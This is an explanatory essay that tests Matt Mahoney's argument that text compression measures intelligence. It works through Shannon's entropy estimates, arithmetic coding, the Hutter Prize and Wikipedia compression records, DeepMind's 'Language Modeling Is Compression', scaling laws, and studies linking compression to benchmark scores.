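# Matt Mahoney's claim that intelligence is compression, tested against large language models

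## What did Mahoney claim, and how does the argument work?

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits while still letting a decoder recover the original exactly. Zip files are a familiar example. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots work this way. A good language model provides most of what a good text compressor needs, for reasons that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s.

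Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes data compressors, has argued since 1999 that a program that predicts text well enough would pass the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Compressed size measures how well a program predicts, so it could serve as a test for AI.

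The argument first appeared in Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page paper at the 1999 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, Mahoney (2000) described a working compressor built around a small neural network. It handled about 10,000 characters a second, whereas an earlier neural compressor had needed days of training on a file of 10 to 20 kilobytes. PAQ, a series of open-source compressors with many contributors, came next. In PAQ, many models each predict the next bit of the file, and Mahoney explains in *The PAQ Data Compression Programs* that a neural network combines their predictions from the seventh version on. In 2006 Mahoney started the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a public ranking of programs by how small they can make enwik9, the first billion bytes of a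 copy of English Wikipedia. Mahoney states that the benchmark's goal is to encourage research in AI and language processing, not to find the best all-purpose compressor.

### Why prediction and compression are one operation

In *Data Compression Explained*, Mahoney (2010) divides a compressor into two parts, a model and a coder. The model estimates the probability of each symbol, and the coder gives shorter codes to more probable symbols. Coding is a solved problem. Shannon proved that the best possible code uses log2(1/p) bits for a symbol of probability p.

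Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three symbols that actually appear in a text. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/64, and log2(64) is also 6. So the size of the compressed file in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the whole text. A model that assigned each of those symbols a probability of 1/2 would have needed only 3 bits. Conversely, a compressor that turns a string into n bits has in effect assigned it a probability of 2^−n.

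Real probabilities are rarely so neat. A symbol with probability 0.9 should cost about 0.15 bits, and there is no such thing as 0.15 of a binary digit. Arithmetic coding gets around this by turning the entire message into a single number. Mahoney, in *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, works through the word "the":

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The letter t, at 10%, gets the slice from 0.70 to 0.80.
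2. Divide that slice in the same way, using the predictions for what follows t. The letter h, at 20%, gets 0.74 to 0.76.
3. Divide again. After "th" the letter e has a probability of 30% and gets 0.746 to 0.752.
4. Output any number in the final interval, say 0.75.

The decoder runs the same predictor. It finds that 0.75 lies in the slice for t, writes t, divides that slice as the encoder did, and repeats the process until it has recovered the word. The final interval has a width of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, and log2(1/0.006) is 7.38 bits. Eight binary digits always suffice for an interval that wide, because multiples of 1/256 lie closer together than 0.006. (The number 0.75 happens to need only two.) Rounding adds at most about one bit to the whole message, however long it is, and the rest of the compressed length depends on the predictor.

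A model's cross-entropy on a text is the average number of bits per symbol needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. When the symbols are characters, it is measured in bits per character (bpc). Mahoney's dissertation page, *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, gives the formula H = (1/|x|) log2(1/P(x)), where |x| is the number of characters in the text x and P(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. The three symbols above would average 2 bpc if they were characters.

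The cross-entropy for a whole source of text is −Σ L(x) log2 M(x), where L is the true distribution and M is the model's. It is lowest when M equals L, and any mismatch adds bits. Mahoney's Turing test argument relies on this fact.

In the 1999 paper, Mahoney also tried to show that better compressors exploit more than spelling. He ran seven programs on two English novels, then scrambled the text by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases, which left the file size and information content unchanged. Scrambling reduced compression more for the better compressors, and Mahoney took this to mean that they make greater use of syntax and meaning. That reading is generous, since he conceded in a later essay that none of the common compression algorithms of the time modelled text beyond the level of the word.

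### How low can the number go?

For data in general, nobody can say how far it can be compressed. The lower limit for a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. For example, a model that treats a million digits of π as random needs 415,241 bytes to store them, but Mahoney notes that programs as short as 52 bytes can print π.

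No procedure can compute this floor for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that program would be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string it prints could not have that complexity. So no general test can certify that a file can't be compressed further.

English is an easier case because people already predict it well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had subjects guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject's first guess was right 79 times. Shannon also pointed out that a list of the number of guesses each symbol took contains the same information as the passage. A mathematically identical twin of the subject could reconstruct the text from those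 numbers alone by making the same guesses.

With 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right in 80 of 100 trials. Shannon used such counts to place the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bpc. The range is wide because the counts don't measure how sure the subject was. Someone who is right 80% of the time might be certain of four letters in five and have no idea about the fifth, or might be 80% sure of every letter, and the second pattern takes more bits to encode. Shannon also warned of considerable sampling error, and the 100-letter figures come from a single subject.

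Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* narrows the range by replacing the human subject with a compressor, whose true cross-entropy is easy to measure. As the program saw more text, the true value fell from 91% of the way between the lower and upper bounds to 62%. Mahoney extrapolated to human readers and concluded that English has an entropy of about 1 bpc, and at most 1.1. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that a trend seen in a crude letter-counting model also holds for people. A 1978 experiment by Thomas Cover and Roger King, in which subjects bet on the next letter, had given 1.3 bpc. Mahoney thinks this is too high because gamblers overrate unlikely events.

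Some people treated these figures as the threshold for AI. When a compressor reached 1.319 bpc on the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia in 2007, Baldrson wrongly announced on the news site Slashdot, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, that it was nearly there. Shannon's range is for text such as novels with the capitals and punctuation removed. Mahoney estimated that these add about 0.25 bpc, and the Wikipedia file is also full of markup. Nobody had measured how well people predict that file.

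### From prediction to the Turing test

The fullest version of the argument is in an essay from 2006, Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Let P(s) be the probability that a string s occurs in human speech or writing. People cannot state these probabilities, but what they say and write follows them by definition. Now suppose that a machine can compute P(s) for every s. A dialogue is also a string. So the machine can work out how probable each answer a is as a reply to a question q:

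P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

which is the share of dialogues beginning with q that go on with a. If 90% of people asked for the colour of roses say "red", the machine says "red" with a probability of 90%. Its answers have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on. The machine need not compare all possible answers, either. It can write one character at a time, drawing each from the next-character probabilities that a compressor would use. LLMs generate text in much the same way.

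Here q can be the whole conversation so far, and conditioning each answer on it keeps the machine from contradicting what it has already said. If the machine drew every answer afresh from the general population, it might give its age as 20 in one reply and 60 in the next.

For simplicity, Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one language model P, and that the judge uses it both to produce answers and to recognise them. He says that relaxing either assumption only helps the machine. If people's models differ, the judge will expect variation and forgive some of the machine's oddities. If the judge doesn't use the same model to recognise answers as to produce them, they may not notice when the machine gives an answer they would rarely give themselves.

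The assumptions hardly matter for a perfect machine, because no judge can do better than chance if its answers have exactly the same distribution as the human contestant's. But Mahoney's reply is too quick when the machine is imperfect, because people can also be better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Many people can hear that a line of dialogue is wrong without being able to write a good one.

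Any machine we can build will be imperfect, and small average errors add up. Suppose a model's cross-entropy on human conversation is 0.05 bits per character above the minimum. Over 1,000 characters, the excess is 50 bits, so a judge who knew both distributions exactly could expect evidence of about 2^50 to 1 for the human. Human judges are far less accurate than that, but the argument still only establishes what happens at the limit and gives little indication of how close to it a machine has to come.

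The P in the argument also differs from any file one can compress. P is the distribution of conversations, while the benchmark uses an encyclopedia. Mahoney connected the two in 1999 by saying that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are ___". That is plausible, but it is an empirical assumption that the mathematics doesn't prove.

### Why optimal compression is the harder problem

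In his 1999 paper, Mahoney made the stronger claim that optimal text compression is harder than the Turing test. Let L, M and J be the distributions of answers for the human, the machine and the judge. In his model, the judge picks as human whichever party gives the less surprising answers, measured by cross-entropy against J. The machine can therefore win even if M does not match L.

In the roses example, suppose the judge expects "red" 90% of the time and some other answer 10% of the time, which matches how people answer. The human's replies then give the judge 0.47 bits of surprise on average. A machine that always says "red" gives only 0.15 bits, so it wins. But the same machine fails as a compressor because it assigns every other answer a probability of zero, so the first "pink" would need a code of infinite length. Optimal compression requires M = L, which means giving the rare answers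 the right probability too.

The result depends on the judge penalising only surprising replies. A judge who talked for an hour might notice that one party never says anything odd, and the shortcut would then fail. A perfect model of human conversation is still sufficient for passing but not necessary, and how imperfect a model can be and still pass depends on the judge.

### Three claims of different strength

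Mahoney's writings run together three claims that need separate support.

The most modest claim is that compression measures how well a program models language. Given Shannon's theorem and arithmetic coding, this is close to a mathematical fact, at least about the particular text compressed. The claim also matters in practice, because software uses language models for tasks such as speech recognition. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly alike, and the software needs a language model to determine that people say the first far more often.

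Mahoney also argues directly for a stronger claim, that ideal text compression is enough to pass the Turing test. The argument is valid given an exact P for conversations. But the resulting machine would answer like a person, which is not always the same as answering correctly. In Turing's sample dialogue, which Mahoney reprints, the respondent adds 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621 instead of 105721. A machine that matched the human distribution would have to make such mistakes as often as people do.

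Mahoney's strongest claim is a heading in the *Rationale*, "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". He offers no independent argument for it and relies on Marcus Hutter's theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that combines universal prediction with choosing actions for reward. In Mahoney's summary, the best such agent assumes that the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed controls its world. Finding that program means compressing the agent's entire history of interaction, in Kolmogorov's sense, which is a much larger task than assigning good probabilities to the next letter of English text.

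In August 2006, Bowery posted the passage to an AI newsgroup in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006). David Kinny replied that Hutter's 2000 paper never mentions compression. He granted that an exact model of an agent's observations would also compress them optimally, but asked what a brute-force method that converges "absurdly slowly" could teach anyone with realistic resources. Mahoney answered that the Hutter-funded prize for compressing Wikipedia exists to support "the lesser goal of language modeling", and that AIXI helps to justify the approach. This concedes a lot, because if AIXI is only background motivation, the case for the benchmark has to rest on the Turing test argument.

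### The objections Mahoney answered

People are intelligent, yet nobody can compress a page of text in their head. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part, which is ranking "roses are red" above "roses are rod". They fail because the compressor and decompressor must agree on every probability exactly, and human estimates vary from day to day, whereas a computer can repeat its calculation perfectly. This is a good answer, and it fits Shannon's twin example, in which a person's guesses would be a lossless code if they had no noise. But compression and intelligence still differ, because good compression depends on accurate numerical probabilities and, if Mahoney is right about gamblers, people are bad at estimating those without being any less intelligent for it.

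A second objection is that people learn much of what they know without words, such as that the sky is blue. Mahoney replies that any knowledge a verbal test can probe can also be acquired verbally. A blind person, for example, knows the colour of the sky from being told. Swimming and recognising a face can't be learned from words alone, but no typed question tests for them. This reply successfully defends the Turing test claim, but it weakens the claim about general intelligence because it leaves out abilities the test can't measure. It also doesn't show that any given file of text contains enough to learn from. In the *Rationale*, Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. LLMs have since settled much of that question in Mahoney's favour.

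Mahoney prefers lossless compression, although lossy compression, which throws away unimportant detail, seems closer to how people remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording. His first reason is practical. Human judges would have to grade text restored from lossy compression, whereas a lossless test is quick, objective and repeatable. His second is that discarding the wording would save little. If there are 1,000 ways to phrase a sentence, discarding the choice between them saves only log2(1000), or about 10 bits. For a sentence of 100 characters at 1 bit per character, that is a tenth of the total. But the 1,000 is a guess, and a million phrasings would make it a fifth. A more serious problem is that cross-entropy counts every bit alike. Saving a bit by predicting "big" rather than "large" improves a model's score as much as saving a bit by predicting the correct answer to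 a sum, so two models with the same score could differ in what they get right.

The *Rationale* answers the question of whether the benchmark will lead to AI with "That is not known." If a program compressed the file as well as people can predict it, Mahoney believed, it would solve the problem of building a language model, but gathering the knowledge for any particular use would remain a separate job. Mahoney sounded more confident in a 2023 mailing-list post, after LLMs had arrived. Mahoney recalled the idea behind the benchmark, that predicting text is "all you need to pass the Turing test", and wrote that the approach was now producing results, with the top compressors using neural networks like those in LLMs.

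## What did "Language Modeling Is Compression" show, and what does model size change?

Mahoney and the other entrants in the benchmark built language models to compress text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used existing large language models as compressors. They fed the predictions of Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla to an arithmetic coder and measured the size of the output. Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI theory Mahoney relies on, is a co-author. The largest Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts.

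"Language Modeling Is Compression" used 1 GB each of text from enwik9, greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. The language models can take in only a few kilobytes at a time, so the researchers cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and the models compressed each piece without access to the others. Text models accept only text, so the researchers turned each byte of image or sound into a character by dropping its lowest bit, and they added the dropped bits to the compressed size.

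The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size, so lower is better. Figures in brackets are for data cut into pieces, and the language models received data only in this form.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 (48.1) | 70.7 (68.6) | 36.4 (38.5) |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 (50.0) | 57.9 (62.4) | 29.9 (38.2) |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 (80.6) | 58.5 (61.7) | 32.2 (37.6) |
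| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 (88.9) | 61.9 (60.9) | 30.9 (30.3) |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | (17.0) | (215.8) | (228.2) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | (8.9) | (53.4) | (23.1) |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | (8.3) | (48.0) | (21.0) |

These numbers come from the main table of the paper's March 2024 version. That version's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, both 4.6 points lower than in the table. The gap suggests that the researchers counted bits differently for the two sets of figures, but the paper doesn't explain it. Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set.

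PNG and FLAC are weaker baselines than they might seem, since LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, beat PNG on images and FLAC on audio. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its success on enwik9 may come partly from training on the same articles. Images and speech are a cleaner test because Chinchilla was trained on text, although Delétang and colleagues could not rule out that a few websites had encoded images or audio as text.

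### Compressing with fixed weights

Chinchilla's weights stay fixed throughout the experiment, so any regularity it uses to compress a photograph must come from its earlier training or from the pixels it has already processed in the same piece. Nothing carries over from one piece to the next. Compression generally improved over the course of a piece, as expected if the model is picking up patterns from the earlier part. Delétang and colleagues call this in-context compression.

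An LLM's ability to compress images and speech seems to depend on broad training. The small Transformer in the table has the same kind of network as an LLM, but it was trained only on enwik8, the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. It compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. This can happen because pixels look nothing like encyclopedia text, so the model assigns them low probabilities, and improbable symbols get long codes.

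The researchers also ran the equivalence backwards and used gzip to generate data. Let ℓ(x) be the length in bits of a text x after compression. Then the probability of the next byte b is

P(b|x) = 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

If adding an "e" lengthens the compressed file by 2 bits and adding a "q" lengthens it by 6, then "e" is 2^4, or 16, times as likely. The probabilities also need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Given 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, Chinchilla continued with fluent sentences about life peers, while gzip produced jumbled letters.

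Part of the problem is that gzip saves space by pointing back to strings it has already stored, and a generator that tries one byte at a time can't account for the saving from a longer string. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, searched for whole continuations that compressed well. Primed on Shakespeare, gzip then produced lines that were much better, though still not English, such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel".

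So every compressor is a kind of language model, but it may be a terrible one. Delétang and colleagues also concede that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that good compression leads to good generated text, because small errors accumulate as a model builds on its own output.

The equivalence in the paper's title was already known in 2023, as its abstract says. The paper cites earlier neural compressors, including Mahoney's from 2000 and one that Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil described in 1994. Other researchers had already used compressors to predict and classify text, and a separate group was compressing text with Llama at about the same time. Delétang and colleagues added tests on images and sound, and carefully examined what happens when the model itself counts towards the compressed size. They did not test whether the models that compressed better were also better at anything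 else.

### What happens when the model counts

The table gives raw compression rates, which ignore the size of the model. The adjusted compression rate includes it, because nobody can decompress the file without the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take 2 bytes each, or 140 GB in total. For 1 GB of text, that is 14,000% of the original size, and adding the 8.3% for the compressed text gives an adjusted rate of about 14,008%. gzip's program takes up only a few kilobytes, so its rate stays at 32.3%.

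Compressing the weights doesn't help enough. The researchers ran gzip on the weights of a small Transformer and reduced them only to 92.2% of their original size. Even if Chinchilla could work just as well at one bit per parameter, it would take up 8.75 GB.

A large model can still save space overall if there is enough data to compress. Chinchilla saves 147 MB per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would offset its own 140 GB after about 950 GB of similar text. Smaller models are better for smaller files, and Delétang and colleagues found that the best model size depends on the size of the dataset. One of their small Transformers has 800,000 parameters and takes up 1.6 MB, while another has 3.2 million and takes up 6.4 MB. On 1 GB of text the larger one compresses better, with an adjusted rate of 17.7% against 21.9%. If their raw rates stayed the same on smaller files, the two would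 be roughly level at 100 MB, and at 10 MB the smaller one would be better, at 38% against 81%.

Bigger models usually predict better, but on a fixed amount of data, extra parameters eventually add more to the combined size of the model and compressed data than their better predictions save.

Online coding (also called prequential coding) avoids sending the weights. The compressor starts with an untrained network whose initial state the decompressor can reproduce. It predicts the next stretch of text, encodes it, trains on it and moves on. The decompressor runs the same program, recovers the first stretch, trains on it the same way and so arrives at the same weights. Only the program and the encoded text count towards the total, so the network can be as large as the hardware allows. The drawbacks are that the network predicts badly at the start and that both sides must do all the training.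 Delétang and colleagues considered online coding too computationally demanding for their models.

### The Wikipedia records

Mahoney's benchmark adds the size of the decompressor to the compressed size of enwik9. The Hutter Prize, which Hutter has funded since 2006, uses the same file and pays €5,000 for each 1% improvement on the record. The prize also counts the size of the compressor.

The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* uses an extreme case to show why the program's size has to be counted. Someone could submit an empty archive and a 1 GB decompressor that contains enwik9 and prints it out. If only the archive counted, that entry would score zero. Each byte of the program also has to count as much as a byte of the archive. If it counted only half as much, contestants would gain by moving the whole archive into the program.

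Online coding suits these rules well. Fabrice Bellard's nncp, which led Mahoney's ranking in 2023, is a Transformer with about 200 million parameters. At 2 bytes each they would fill 400 MB, but Mahoney charges nncp only 628,955 bytes for its program because the network learns everything else from the file as it goes. cmix, in second place, blends the predictions of many smaller models, as PAQ does. In 2023 nncp had compressed the file to 10.7% of its size and cmix to 11.0%. The results since then are better:

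| Program | Total bytes | Share of enwik9 | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| fx2-cmix-T (prize record, July 2026) | 100,424,672 | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| tufazip (September 2026) | 105,388,353 | 10.5% | 0.84 |
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 10.7% | 0.86 |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 10.8% | 0.87 |
| fx2-cmix (prize record, September 2024) | 110,793,128 | 11.1% | 0.89 |

Nobody won the prize for almost 22 months after September 2024. Then three awards came within four weeks, in June and July 2026. The last went to Vladimir Ivanov, who earned €37,300 for fx2-cmix-T, an improvement of about 7.5%. Hutter had written in his FAQ that he expected at most 1% a year.

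*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a program that combines the two ways of handling weights. The program ships with a small pretrained network of 34 million parameters, stored in 4.33 MB, or about one bit per parameter. It copies two trained layers into twelve to make a network of 163 million parameters, which continues to learn as it compresses. The program was second on Mahoney's benchmark when Tommy He submitted it. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November a dozen other programs could beat it, all of which combine a neural network with other methods.

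### Does a human-level score mean human-level ability?

These scores are evidence against treating Shannon's estimate as a threshold for AI. He estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for human readers, and nncp is well inside it at 0.86 bits per byte. Yet nncp has learned only from a gigabyte of encyclopedia text and can't hold a conversation.

In 2007, Baldrson announced that a compressor written by Alexander Rhatushnyak was nearly at the threshold. Rhatushnyak won the prize again in May 2009 with 1.278 bits per character on enwik8, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. This result crossed the supposed threshold, but no AI appeared. On enwik9, 1.3 bits per byte corresponds to 162.5 MB, and 31 programs in Mahoney's March 2026 ranking do better. One of them, bsc-m03, finishes in under three minutes and mainly rearranges the text so that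 characters with similar contexts sit together.

Mahoney's 2006 tests suggest that this result isn't due to markup making the file easier to compress than ordinary English. Hutter's FAQ puts enwik9 at about 75% clean text and 25% tables, links and formatting code. *About the Test Data* describes how Mahoney stripped the file down to what a reader would see and reduced it to Shannon's alphabet. Most of the best compressors needed about the same number of bits per character for the clean text as for the original, and the strongest, a version of PAQ, needed 3% more. If the same held for nncp, it would need about 0.88 bits per character, which is still well within the human range.

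The cleaning removed capitals and punctuation along with the markup, and the easily predicted parts of what it removed may have offset the hard ones. Mahoney's experiment therefore doesn't prove that markup is as hard to predict as prose, but it does mean that markup alone can't explain away the comparison with Shannon.

Repetition probably matters too. The middle of enwik9 contains a large group of articles on American towns, apparently generated from census tables, and their sentences remain after the cleaning. According to Bellard's page *NNCP*, nncp compresses enwik8 to 1.19 bits per byte and all of enwik9 to 0.86. Some of that difference comes from having more text to learn from, and some presumably from the repetitive town articles.

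A bigger problem is that there is no human score for this file. Hutter's FAQ gives 75 MB for human performance, but that is just Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character multiplied by a billion characters. Nobody knows how well Shannon's subjects would have predicted timestamps, foreign names or the population of Titusville, Pennsylvania.

Even a proper measurement might not make the threshold a reliable sign of understanding. A compressor can store exact details from hundreds of megabytes of earlier text, which no reader can do, and it may gain enough from this to make up for a weak grasp of meaning. Hutter's FAQ argues that compression needs understanding, but one of its examples also illustrates this problem. The example removes twelve words from an encyclopedia sentence about character codes. Simple pattern matching is enough to guess "HTML" and "XML". Guessing "two", the number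 of code types the sentence goes on to list, takes some idea of counting, but a program that misses that word loses only a few bits.

It is also unclear whether the score measures the intelligence of the program or of its programmers. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's prize entry *fx2-cmix* includes a transformation made for Wikipedia's format and a revised order for the articles. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether winning programs learn syntax or meaning, or just formatting, and suspects that recent ones overfit this file. Hutter accepts in his FAQ that there is some tuning, but he expects major progress to come from programs that learn the rules for themselves.

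Mahoney's Turing test argument is about conversation, not encyclopedias, so these results don't refute it. They do show that a single compression score isn't enough to infer human-level ability. Chinchilla's 8.3% and nncp's 10.7% look fairly close, and seeing Wikipedia in training may have helped Chinchilla. Chinchilla's results on photographs and speech are better evidence of general ability than its results on enwik9.

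### Should the size of the model count?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that the size rule is right in theory but has made the prize irrelevant in practice. AI now improves through huge models trained on huge collections of text, and a contest limited to 1 GB of data and one processor core rules these out almost automatically. A new model that is 1 TB larger than the old one and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress 800 TB of text to make up for its extra size. Gwern adds that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. This seems fair, since the Transformer in nncp came from mainstream research.

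Gwern would stop counting a program's size in its score and would prevent cheating by testing on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would train on whatever they liked and submit a finished program, and the organisers would test how well it predicted the following month's changes to Wikipedia, using a fixed amount of computing power. Everyone would also receive the current champion's predictions, so the score would measure only what an entrant added to them.

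This design is attractive, but it lacks some of what Mahoney wanted from a benchmark. Scores from different months would not be comparable, because some months have more surprising news than others. Later models may also have trained on the text once it is public, so nobody can fairly rerun the test on them.

The best argument for keeping the size rule is that it makes memorisation pointless without requiring a secret test set. Hutter points out in his FAQ that a test set drawn from Wikipedia is of little use against a network trained on the whole internet, and that nobody can be certain a hidden test set hasn't leaked. Chinchilla's score on enwik9 has this weakness. The rule doesn't forbid large networks, since they can learn while compressing the text.

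Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, argues that restricting Hutter Prize contestants to a single general-purpose processor rewards ideas that don't depend on whichever chips the industry favours. The 2026 results give this some support. Ivanov's program met the prize's limits of one core and less than 10 GB of memory, and it beat tufazip, which needs two of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors for about a week.

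But both of those programs learn almost everything from the same gigabyte. The size rule works well for comparing how much programs can extract from a fixed text, but badly for comparing models that bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Hutter's FAQ suggests larger collections of text as one remedy, and with a few terabytes, a model like Chinchilla could compress enough to make up for its size. But at nncp's speed of nearly three days per gigabyte, a single terabyte would take about eight years.

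## Do models that predict better turn out more capable?

Mahoney's benchmark fixes the text at one gigabyte. Other researchers increased the amount of text, model size and computing power together, and from 2020 they had formulas for how much the models' predictions would improve.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how prediction loss falls as model size, data and computing power grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that this loss, measured as cross-entropy, followed a power law in each of the three, as long as the other two weren't limiting it. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cut the loss by about 16%, while the exact shape of the network mattered much less.

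Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to get a better formula, which they published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, where a token is a chunk of text that averages four or five characters in English. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. E is the loss that remains as both of these terms approach zero. The fitted values are A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411, b = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

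DeepMind built the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to test these results and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a total loss of 1.94, including 0.08 for its limited size and 0.16 for its limited data. Chinchilla outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large but was trained on much less text with the same amount of computing power.

E, which is 1.69, estimates the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It is in natural-log units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to 2.44 bits per token. At four to five characters per token, that is 0.49 to 0.61 bits per character (bpc). This is around the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bpc and about half of Mahoney's estimate of 1 bpc, even though Hoffmann's text included capitals and punctuation, which Mahoney expected to add 0.25 bpc.

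No model has reached E, and its estimated value depends on the fit. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data and got 1.82, or 0.53 to 0.66 bpc under the same assumptions.

English may not have a single entropy per character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's guessing game with four open models, giving them up to about 10,000 characters of context. With 100 characters, the models' scores fell within Shannon's bounds. On web pages the scores were still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, but on poetry they seemed to stop falling. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg had suggested that the entropy per character might keep falling towards zero as the context grows. Scheibner and colleagues consider this consistent with their results, though the decline is much slower than short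 passages would suggest.

So any estimate of the entropy of English has to specify the length of context and the kind of text. In the experiment behind Shannon's range, the subject saw at most 100 letters, and Mahoney's 1 bpc is a reasonable estimate for passages of about that length. The newer figures may also be somewhat too low for unseen text, because the models could have trained on some of the public collections used to test them.

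### What Mahoney expected from more data

Mahoney had three reasons for thinking that a gigabyte was about right. Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine with 10^9 bits of memory would pass his test, and a gigabyte of text compresses to about that size at 1 bit per character. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people hold about 10^9 bits in long-term memory. And a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime.

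Mahoney objected to a larger file mainly because a program with as much text as Google had could estimate how likely a sentence is by counting how often it occurs, without needing to learn grammar or meaning. A larger file would also have strained the computers of 2006.

Chinchilla's training text was about 6,000 times larger than enwik9, but the model still didn't predict mainly by counting word sequences. Most long sentences are new, so they have no earlier occurrences to count, and the network couldn't store all the counts anyway. At a loss of 1.94, its training text would compress to about 3.9 trillion bits, or 56 bits for every parameter. The model can therefore memorise some passages, but it has to predict the rest from general patterns. The shortage of parameters forced it to generalise, as Mahoney had wanted a shortage of data to do.

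Mahoney was right that learning from so much text is inefficient. People become fluent on a gigabyte or less, and no language model has come close to that. He also argued for relaxing the limits on processors and memory as hardware improved, while keeping the data limited. Using more computing power did make models more capable, but developers also trained them on much more data.

Mahoney's rule for the size of a network has held up less well. *Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression* (ram, 2025) reports his reply to a request for comments on the Hutter Prize mailing list. He said that a network's capacity, at around one bit per parameter, should match the compressed size of its training data, which for enwik9 means about 800 million parameters. But Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion parameters and, according to Scheibner and colleagues, was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Even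 if each token compressed to a single bit, that would be more than 7,000 bits per parameter.

By Mahoney's rule, a model of that size should reach its capacity after about 220 million tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 3.9 at that point and 2.1 at 9 trillion tokens. The second figure extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the formula, but the gap is too large for extrapolation error to explain. The rule may still be a fair guide to how much a network can memorise, which matters more when compressing one fixed file.

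### Loss and benchmark scores

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, not what the model can do. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two across 31 public models (19 general-purpose, nine for code and three for mathematics).

They collected roughly 100 million characters each of web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, all from June to October 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They measured compression in bits per character because different models split text into different tokens, and they gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. Then they ran the models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

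In each of the three areas, average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. This is much better evidence for Mahoney's idea than the Wikipedia records, because the text was fresh and the models came from many organisations.

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train a model to answer requests, after which it predicts replies to queries rather than text in general, so its compression of a web page is no longer a fair measure. The researchers also relied on a common belief at the time, that a model gets its intelligence from the first stage of training and that later stages change it little. Gains from reinforcement learning have since made that belief hard to defend. The researchers also excluded poorly trained models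 because such models' scores are noisy, which probably made the results fit the line more closely.

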